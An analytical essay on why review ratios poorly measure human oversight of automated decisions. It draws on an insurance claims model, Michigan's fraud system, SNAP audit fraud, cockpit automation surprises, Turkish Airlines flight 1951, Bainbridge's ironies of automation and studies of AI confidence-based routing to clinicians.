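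The results differ because the error rate differs among the claims that reviewers see. When 3% of claims are wrong, there are about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the detection rate must be more than 32 times the false override rate for review to correct more errors than it introduces. In the targeted group, 9% are wrong, so the detection rate only has to be about ten times the false override rate. Therefore, as software improves and errors become rarer, reviewing everything becomes more likely to do harm unless the reviewers improve too.

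A detection rate therefore means little without the false override rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the extreme case of a checker who detects every error by rejecting everything. The paper models a check as a noisy measurement, with the checker raising an alarm when the measurement exceeds a threshold. A checker with more evidence can detect more errors at the same rate of false alarms, but one who only becomes more suspicious also raises more false alarms. In that model, a reviewer who starts with 30% detection and 1% false overrides, and becomes suspicious enough to detect 50%, will wrongly override about 3.6% of correct decisions. Across the whole office, that change catches 60 more errors and creates 250 new ones.

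*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) turns this trade-off into a rule for deciding which cases to review. Let q be the probability that the automated result is correct, r the probability that it is wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. Accepting the result immediately has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL, so review is better only if

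q < 1 − r − c/L

For full review in the claims office, q is 97% and r is 3.07%, so the condition fails even if the reviewers are unpaid. For the targeted group, q is 91% and r is about 2.7%. Chohlas-Wood assumes a labour cost of $40 an hour, so fifteen minutes of review costs $10, and reviewing this group saves money if the average wrong decision costs more than about $160. Because the result depends on the cost of a wrong decision, an office that handles claims for both broken phones and burnt-down houses should not apply the same review ratio to both.

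### What coverage is good for

The review ratio still has some value, because case review can correct an error only if someone looks at the case. When the ratio is zero, the second factor in the formula is also zero, and even highly skilled reviewers correct nothing.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system find claimants guilty of fraud without any staff involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state later reviewed 22,427 cases and found that 93% of the automated decisions it checked were wrong. Findings with some staff involvement were wrong less often. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017) states that the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

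The cases that went to staff may have differed from the rest, and the second review was only about half finished, so we can't conclude from the comparison that human involvement halved the error rate. But we shouldn't dismiss the comparison entirely, because a person who looks at a fraud finding has at least some chance of noticing that it is absurd. Michigan also provides evidence against relying on the ratio, since staff had been involved in thousands of findings that the agency later threw out. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. Staff could have examined hundreds of such cases one at a time without anyone realising that the method was at fault.

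Coverage has a second use if the office chooses the cases at random, because the sample then supports conclusions about the decisions that nobody reviewed. Suppose reviewers check 300 random claims and find no errors. If a proportion p of all decisions were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. With no events in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

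The rule holds only if reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.5), or 2%. At the 30% detection rate of a three-minute review, the limit is 3.3%, which is higher than the claims office's true error rate of 3%. The office would have about a 7% chance of finding no errors in 300 of these reviews, while 300 customers a month received wrong decisions.

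The precision of an error rate estimated from a random sample depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the review ratio. A random sample of 300 claims is almost as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000, although the ratio is 0.03% in the first case and 3% in the second. An insurer that reports a ratio of 0.03% may therefore know its error rate quite well.

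Targeted review can't provide this knowledge by itself. The claims office's risk score leaves 120 errors among the 8,000 unreviewed claims, and the office can't discover them from the claims it does review. It also doesn't know that the score captures 60% of the errors. It could find out by moving 75 of its 500 review hours from targeted claims to 300 random unreviewed ones, which should contain four or five errors. The SNAP programme does something similar on a large scale. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, interview them again and work out what each should have received. The federal government uses the results to estimate every state's error rate.

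### When a higher ratio means a worse system

When software sends its least confident decisions to reviewers, the review ratio can rise because the software has become worse at distinguishing its good decisions from its bad ones.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems that audited patients' medical records. A typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and any verdict below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The researchers set each system's threshold using 375 cases and tested it on 375 others, aiming to show statistically that at least 76% of final verdicts were correct.

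Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own. When the researchers chose the thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the verdicts right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 still ended up less reliable, with 82.8% of final verdicts correct compared with 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

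The explanation lies in the cases that nobody reviewed. Overall reliability is a weighted average:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed cases

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of their cases right. Under that assumption, the published figures imply that the verdicts accepted without review were about 84% correct for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence was better than GPT-5.4's at indicating which answers were wrong, so its errors were more likely to reach a clinician. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence indicated wrong answers.

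The gap of ten percentage points shouldn't be taken too literally. Some systems state only a few levels of confidence, so the threshold can move only in large steps and may send far more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, even though they were equally accurate alone and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Chatrath and colleagues therefore call the review burden at a single target a noisy summary. The heading above the GPT-5.4 comparison in *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu's summary for a general audience, contains the phrase "opposite deployment verdicts", which is an exaggeration because both systems passed.

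A low ratio is not a reliable sign of quality either. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and failed the test. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed with a ratio of 100%, but only because clinicians decided every case, so its reliability was the 90% that the researchers had assumed for clinicians. No amount of review could have raised any system above 90%. These results depend heavily on that assumption, and nobody measured how well clinicians would do on the cases they received, which are probably harder than average.

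Suppose that the claims office's software sends uncertain claims to reviewers, and that the review ratio rises from 20% to 35% after an update. The manager could truthfully report that people are examining more decisions than ever, but the ratio may have risen because the software can no longer handle a common type of claim reliably.

### The ratio as a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites work by Manheim and Garrabrant that traces the effect to several mechanisms, including selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. All of these could affect the review ratio. A regulator who praises the offices with the highest ratios will select some whose software is bad at flagging its own likely errors. A manager who raises the ratio by shortening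 each review also changes the detection rate. Reviewers who know that the case-management system logs every file they open can raise the ratio by opening files without checking them.

The second mechanism does not require dishonesty, because everyone involved could sincerely believe that oversight had improved. If head office orders the claims office to go from reviewing a targeted 20% of decisions to reviewing all of them with the same staff, the number of errors caught falls from 144 to 90, and a net gain of 126 becomes a net loss of 7.

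Such a target becomes harder to meet honestly as the number of decisions grows. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 without comparable growth in its review team, so the share reviewed falls from 10% to 5%. It argues that insurers should not start with a percentage but should first settle which decisions the software may make. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly and C is the reviewers' total time. If a proper review of a claim takes fifteen minutes, the claims office would need 2,500 hours to review everything and has 500. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. Naito presents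 this as uncalibrated theory, and the growth rate is only an example.

An office that keeps its review ratio at 100% while its volume grows may not notice that it is missing more errors. Suppose the claims office doubles to 20,000 claims and 600 errors a month, with the same 500 hours for review. Reviewers now have 90 seconds per claim, and their detection rate drops from 30% to, say, 15%. They still catch 90 errors a month, and the review ratio is still 100%, but the errors they miss rise from 210 to 510. The missed errors don't appear in any report, because the office can count only the errors that somebody notices.

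SNAP's quality-control samples show that people can manipulate a review when money depends on the figure it produces. The federal government used to pay bonuses to states that reported the lowest or most improved error rates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia admitted that it had hired a consultant who trained its reviewers to use "whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct or, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers objected that this lacked integrity, and Virginia admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated them into doing it. The state improperly received bonuses for 2011, 2012 and 2013. When Louisiana later settled similar allegations, the department had also reached settlements with Wisconsin, Texas, Alaska and the consultant, and had recovered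 over $36 million in all.

Virginia manipulated an error rate, which is a better measure than a review ratio, and the random sample was worthless once reviewers could remove the awkward cases. The incentive to manipulate error rates will grow in October 2027, when states with a rate of 6% or more will have to start paying at least 5% of their SNAP benefits themselves. Chohlas-Wood notes that this could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Virginia's reviewers had to record wrong decisions as correct to cheat on the error rate, but reviewers with a target for the review ratio could meet it without recording anything false, by spending less time on each case.

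## Automation surprise in the cockpit

The calculations for the claims office used an assumed detection rate. Research on airline pilots helps explain why that rate can be low even when skilled people are trying to do the job well. Pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers can use flight recorders and simulators to reconstruct what the pilots did, sometimes second by second.

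### Modes and the mode display

An airliner can fly most of its route automatically. The autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust, and a flight management computer stores the route with its planned altitudes and speeds. The pilots type the route into the computer and can also use a panel of knobs and buttons to set a new altitude, speed or heading directly.

A plane can respond differently to the same setting depending on its mode, or the state its system is in, just as a key types a capital letter when caps lock is on. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes an airliner in which pilots use one display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. Descents of 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same on the display, but at a typical landing speed the first is about four times as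 steep.

A typical airliner has about 25 autoflight modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Several are active at once because thrust, turning, and climbing or descending each have their own. Each pilot's main screen shows the active modes as a row of abbreviations. For example, "VNAV PTH" means that the plane is following the vertical path stored in the flight management computer. When a mode changes, a green box briefly surrounds the new abbreviation. Boeing researchers found that pilots missed 30–40% of these changes.

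Modes often change without a command from the pilot. A climbing plane that reaches its target altitude switches by itself to a mode that holds it there. If a pilot sets a descent so steep that the speed leaves the permitted range, the software may switch to a mode that protects the speed, which changes the rate of descent. Pilots can also change a mode by accident. Rosenkrans quotes a captain whose first officer cleaned the controls with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. In light turbulence, neither pilot noticed the slow climb until an alert came on after the plane had risen 250 feet.

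### From pilots' questions to a mechanism

In the 1980s the researcher Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, which had one of the new computerised cockpits. Among pilots with more than a year's experience of the plane, roughly 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said it had modes and features they didn't understand. Wiener used to say that pilots in such a cockpit most often asked about three things: the automation's current action, the reason for it and the action that would follow. Sarter and Woods, who recount this, added a fourth question, which was how the crew had got into that mode.

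An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline for examples. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to reply. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In nine reports, the plane did not begin its descent at the point where it should have. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 without entering the new altitude in the computer. By the time they worked out why the plane was not descending, they had passed the descent point.

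Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide. The automation acts when the pilot hasn't just given it a command, so nothing prompts the pilot to check what it has done. The display gives weak feedback, so a pilot who isn't looking for a change can easily miss it. The pilot also has gaps in their understanding of how the system works, so they neither expect the change nor see why it matters. Pilots usually discover the problem from the plane's behaviour rather than the display, for instance when the plane flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

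These pilots lack mode awareness, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. An accurate display doesn't guarantee it. Rosenkrans describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

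Pilots can also fail to apply what they know about the modes. When Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots abandon a takeoff in a simulator, 65% did not realise the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. An office supervisor who can recite the software's rules might similarly fail to apply them to a live problem.

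### Looking at the wrong mode

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes to investigate whether surprised pilots had failed to look at the mode display. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The second pilot in the cockpit acted as an experimenter, and someone in another location played air traffic control.

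The researchers filled the hour with events that called for close monitoring. They changed the runway before takeoff, directed the plane off its programmed route and altered its cruising altitude. They also made the mode display show a false mode three times and removed a guidance signal during the landing. After the flight, they tested how well the pilots understood the modes.

The pilots watched basic information, such as speed and altitude, far more than they watched the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed by itself.

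In one event, the plane was cruising in a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. Unless the pilot restored VNAV PTH, the plane would fly past the point where it should begin its descent. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the plane was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display when it showed the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose plane failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

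If the four pilots who acted had also looked at the display, 13 of the 20 pilots (65%) looked, and only 4 of those 13 corrected the mode. These figures are imprecise because there were so few pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such pilots who would correct the mode after looking at it runs from about 9% to 61%. But the pilots were experienced, flew only this type of plane, and knew researchers were recording them, so it is hard to attribute the result to ignorance of the cockpit or indifference.

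In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman use this result to argue that looking, noticing, understanding and acting are separate steps. A pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday. Someone concentrating can also miss something in plain view. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the viewers following one element of the action in a video missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Before Spanair flight 5022 crashed, a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for takeoff.

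A pilot may read "VNAV ALT" correctly without knowing that the plane will not descend in that mode. Eye-tracking data don't show whether the nine pilots failed to take in the letters or failed to understand what they meant. The data also don't set a strict upper limit on awareness, since pilots can notice some changes with their peripheral vision.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence of awareness, because it normally requires all the earlier steps. They still recommend checking the pilot's understanding. For example, the pilot who handled the abandoned takeoff correctly by following procedure might have done badly in a situation that the procedure did not cover.

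Opening a case file corresponds to a pilot looking at the mode. A reviewer who opens the burst-pipe claim still has to notice the date on the invoice, realise what it means and stop the payment. The detection rate depends on both noticing and understanding, while a review ratio based on opened files counts only whether the reviewer looked. In the 747 simulator, such a ratio would have scored the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing as highly as the four who corrected it.

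Requiring reviewers to record a reason would help only if the reason showed what they had understood. A reviewer could write "Dates checked" after comparing the policy with the invoice, or after looking at each separately and seeing nothing odd.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The captain, who had close to 11,000 hours on the 737, was training a first officer who was new to the plane, so a third, fully qualified pilot was observing in the cockpit. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The Board also commissioned Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009),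 which reconstructs the crew's actions during the last eleven minutes.

The plane had two radio altimeters, which use radio signals to measure height above the ground. The left one was faulty and gave a height of −8 feet during the approach. The crew had some warning of the fault. At around 8,000 feet, the horn that warns of landing without the wheels down sounded, and the captain mentioned the radio altimeter.

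The pilots were using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the working altimeter. Their manuals and training gave them no reason to think the left one still mattered. But the autothrottle was using the left altimeter, and its software did not detect that the reading was wrong.

Air traffic control directed the plane onto its final approach close to the runway and above the normal descent path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. The crew selected a descent mode at 09:24:13 UTC. A second later the autothrottle, which was receiving a height reading close to zero, entered a mode meant for the last moments of a landing and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The mode display showed "RETARD".

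On the 737 that word stands for two different modes. In one, used during an ordinary descent, the autothrottle reduces thrust but can later prevent the plane from flying too slowly. In the other, used just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet, it reduces thrust to idle and keeps it there. The crew could not tell from the display which mode was active. For the next 70 seconds they had little reason to ask, because they needed idle thrust. During this time the observing pilot told the captain that the radio altimeter had failed, and the captain answered "okay".

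At about 750 feet the speed fell below 144 knots, the speed the crew had selected, and the autothrottle did not add thrust. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the plane on its descent path. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The captain and first officer were going through the landing checklist, calling out the speed brake, the landing gear and the flaps. The observing pilot told the cabin crew to take their seats. By the end of that announcement, the plane had slowed to about 110 knots.

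At 460 feet the control columns began to shake, warning the pilots that the wings were about to lose lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the plane had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

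Dekker emphasises that the crew would have had to notice something that did not happen to discover the problem earlier. The speed did not stop falling when it reached 144 knots, and the mode display did not change. People find such non-events very hard to notice, especially when the machine has so far done what they expected. Dekker criticises the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in effect told crews to distrust the automation and watch it more closely.

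The Dutch Safety Board puts more weight on the crew's failure to monitor the speed and the angle of the nose, and on their incorrect response to the stall warning. It also notes that the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach if they had not finished preparing for landing by 1,000 feet.

Dekker's argument is convincing about the mode, because the crew could not have told from the word "RETARD" which of the two modes was active. It is less convincing about the speed, which was visibly too low for nearly half a minute. The Board's criticism is fair on that point, even though the crew were busy with required checks.

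Someone who asked whether people were in charge of flight 1951 could have learned that three qualified pilots were present and that two of them were working through a checklist, without learning whether anyone was watching the speed. A claims reviewer can likewise complete every box on a form and still miss a mistake that the form doesn't cover.

Adding another person doesn't necessarily help if everyone watches the same things. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The monitoring pilot's gaze paralleled the flying pilot's, so both could neglect the same instrument. Two office reviewers who examine the same claim face a similar risk if they follow the same routine.

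### How often surprises happen

Accident reports can't show how common automation surprises are, because they leave out the flights on which a surprise did no harm. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, therefore surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flying. They estimated that each pilot experiences about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, in which the plane does something it should not. Each pilot has an event serious enough to report only about once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

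The pilots in the survey made a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights. Only one of the surprises they described damaged a plane. The estimate is rough because the pilots volunteered for the survey and answered from memory. It also omits mode changes that nobody noticed, so pilots probably misunderstood their automation more often than they reported.

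An American working group of government and industry experts, launched in 2006, also studied this problem, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its report in 2013. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) quotes the report's conclusion about errors with flight management systems: "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". The working group thought that training could improve, but that such complex systems also needed other remedies.

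Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, cite the FAA's 2013 findings as part of a worldwide call for better monitoring by pilots. They argue that monitoring means making sense of a situation, not just scanning the instruments in the right order. A pilot who doesn't expect the autothrottle to stop controlling the speed has little reason to check whether it has.

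### Too much trust or a mistaken model?

Researchers disagree about why people miss what automation is doing. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the main problem is complacency. People come to trust automation that usually works, so they pay it too little attention and rely on its output instead of looking for evidence themselves, a habit that can strengthen with each hour that passes without a problem.

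In the sensemaking account that Rankin, Woltjer and Field described in 2016, people interpret what they see by fitting it to what they expect. They may look carefully and still explain away an odd reading until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The main problem in this account is that people have a mistaken or incomplete model of the system and work in a setting that does little to correct it.

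De Boer and Dekker used answers from the Dutch survey, in which 180 pilots had described their latest surprise, to try to decide between the accounts. They reasoned that if complacency were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce trust. But 59% of the pilots reported no change in trust, and only 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of a six-point scale. They also expected complacent pilots to need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89% said they had discovered the surprise themselves.

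Finally, De Boer and Dekker compared the causes that pilots named. The most common was a system malfunction, at 63%, followed by wrong manual input at 24% and lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems at 19%. The figure for too much trust or complacency was 12%. They conclude that all three results favour sensemaking.

The survey is weaker evidence than this suggests. The 63% is a share of the 180 surprises, but the 12% for complacency is a share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. Pilots mentioned complacency 38 times, which is 21% of the number of surprises. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots named the two causes about equally often.

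De Boer and Dekker also interpret most reports of a "malfunction" as misunderstandings, because aircraft systems rarely fail. They may often be right, but they did not check this in the survey. A surprise can also involve both a malfunction and a misunderstanding. On flight 1951, an altimeter was faulty and the crew did not know that the autothrottle depended on it.

The other two results have similar weaknesses. People may not recognise their own complacency or may not want to admit it, and pilots may remember the problems they solved better than the ones a colleague pointed out. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports but consider selective memory a rather far-fetched explanation. Their statistical tests show that pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the options, but neither account predicts an even spread. Dekker had also criticised the concept of complacency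 long before the survey, as the dispute over situation awareness showed.

The eye-tracking study better supports the claim that mistaken models matter, because its researchers tested what pilots knew and recorded where they looked. They found that gaps in understanding contributed to the failures. Even so, the study doesn't rule out complacency. Some pilots apparently never looked at the wrong mode, and De Boer and Dekker concede that looking without seeing can count as a lapse of attention under the complacency account. Mistaken models and complacency can easily occur together, and experiments that vary the reliability of automation are better suited than a survey to isolating complacency.

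If reviewers miss errors because they trust the software too much, raising the share of decisions an office reviews will help only if each review gets real attention. Giving the same people more files, nearly all of them correct, could even strengthen their trust and lower the share of errors they catch. The office would do better to find out how carefully reviewers check each case.

If reviewers misunderstand the software, careful checking may not be enough. In the storm-damage example, reviewers could correct every wrongful refusal they saw without realising that a rule had changed. The review ratio was already 100%, so the office could not have raised it. However, the office could have told reviewers about the new rule or shown them the refusals side by side.

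Boeing has pursued a similar solution for pilots. Rosenkrans describes a proposed cockpit design that replaces the usual 25 or so modes with seven and labels them by what the plane is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots would have fewer rules to remember and could check the label against the plane's movement.

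## Degrees of automation and the loss of awareness

The autothrottle on flight 1951 chose the engines' thrust and set it. Other automation does much less. For example, some screens just show pilots the traffic around them. Researchers have spent decades testing whether people lose track of a system more easily when it does more of the work. If they do, two offices with the same review ratio could differ greatly in what their staff know, because the ratio doesn't measure how much of each decision the software makes.

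### Four stages and three offices

A machine can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. It can do more or less of the work within each stage, which researchers call its level of automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. To help a pilot assess the situation, it can display all the nearby aircraft (a low level) or only the one posing the greatest threat (a high level). To help the pilot choose what to do, it can suggest climbing or turning left, or order a climb.

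The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more within a stage. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, software that analyses a claim thoroughly but suggests no outcome isn't clearly more or less automated than software that does little analysis but suggests three possible outcomes.

In each of the three versions of the claims office below, the software handles all 10,000 claims and a person spends three minutes on every claim.

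| | Assisting office | Recommending office | Deciding office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering documents | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysing them | Software points out discrepancies | Software | Software |
| Choosing to pay or refuse | Handler | Software proposes, reviewer accepts or changes | Software |
| Carrying out the choice | Handler | Software, once the reviewer agrees | Software, unless the reviewer stops it |
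| Review ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strictly speaking, the assisting office's software makes no decisions or recommendations, but an office that counts every claim its software processed would report 100% in all three cases.

With the burst-pipe claim, the assisting office's software might flag that the plumber's invoice is older than the policy, and the claim would stay open until a handler decided what to do. The recommending office's reviewer would see the word "pay" and a button to agree. In the deciding office, the payment would go out that night unless the reviewer objected. A manager will notice the backlog when a handler in the assisting office is distracted, but would see no sign of a distracted reviewer in the deciding office, because payments there go out anyway.

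### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation undermines its own supervision comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants that run continuous or batch processes. The core of the argument runs as follows:

- Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator.
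- They leave the operator to check that the machine is working, and to take over if it isn't.
- To check the machine, the operator has to know what it should be doing.
- To take over, the operator needs skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant.
- People gain and keep this skill and knowledge largely by doing the task themselves, which automation stops them from doing.

It follows that automation gives the operator a job that only somebody still running the plant by hand could do well.

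Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task". A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more factors into account, so an operator can't confirm in real time that it is following those rules and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which decisions are acceptable.

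Taking over from automation is hard partly because operators get out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are making the plant behave erratically. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to run a plant by hand.

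Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly step in has no chance to prepare this way.

Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, to train them on a simulator. The operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, because they so rarely get to intervene.

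When applied to the claims office, the argument's weakest premise is that the machine does the job better. The office bought its software to save time and money, and an experienced handler with the whole file would outperform it. Even a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the software can be useful if they are different mistakes. If the software never reads invoices, for example, a handler who would get 6% of claims wrong alone, twice the software's error rate, could still catch the burst-pipe error.

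The premise about skill is harder to reject. The office's best reviewers probably learned to recognise a bad claim by deciding claims themselves. A recruit who has only agreed or disagreed with software has had much less of that practice.

### Out of the loop

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested part of this reasoning in an experiment. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

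Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss of awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Working out a route requires people to relate the facts to one another, a step they can skip when they watch a route appear. Passive processing can begin on the first day, unlike the fading of skills that Bainbridge described, which takes months or years.

They called the difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The term is easily confused with "human in the loop". A reviewer who must approve every payment is in the loop as offices use the phrase, but is out of the loop in Endsley's sense if they have stopped following what the system does. An office could therefore have a review ratio of 100% while its entire workforce is out of the loop in Endsley's sense.

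### Eighteen experiments

Individual experiments on this question have given conflicting results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers expected more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

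Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between the two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of versions in which the more automated one has the higher result, minus the number in which it has the lower result, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, three versions make three pairs, and if the result rises with automation in two of them and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Tau is 1 if the result always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

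Across 16 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51, so people generally did better with more automation as long as it worked. The correlation was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed (nine experiments) and −0.29 for situation awareness (11 experiments).

The result for awareness is the least secure of the three. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no relationship and two found that it rose. One of the two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley co-wrote. The average effect is only just statistically significant (p = .049) on a one-tailed test, which considers only an effect in the expected direction. A test for an effect in either direction would give a p-value of about .10. Wickens's own slides describe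 the effect as weak though significant.

Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity also partly applies to the measure of awareness. Some experiments asked people questions about the situation, but the meta-analysis also counted following wrong advice, or failing to respond to a problem the automation had missed, as a sign of poor awareness.

In the figure of −0.34, "failure" means that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. In the claims office, this would happen if the software crashed and staff had to decide claims themselves. The figure doesn't measure how often people notice that working software has made a wrong decision, which is the detection rate. The ranks also don't show how much worse people did, because a small but statistically significant loss gets the same rank as a disastrous one.

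### Between analysing and choosing

The researchers' most useful conclusion for an office is that people are much more vulnerable once a machine chooses for them. They looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated version chose an action and the less automated one only helped people understand the situation. In these, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

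They attribute this to the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember what they produce themselves better than what they are shown. Someone who chooses an action has to think about the state of the system, and can use that knowledge if the machine fails.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Judging by the published correlations, only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. In one of them, performance after the failure varied with the degree of automation, but situation awareness didn't. The boundary between analysing and choosing is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but these six experiments give it little support.

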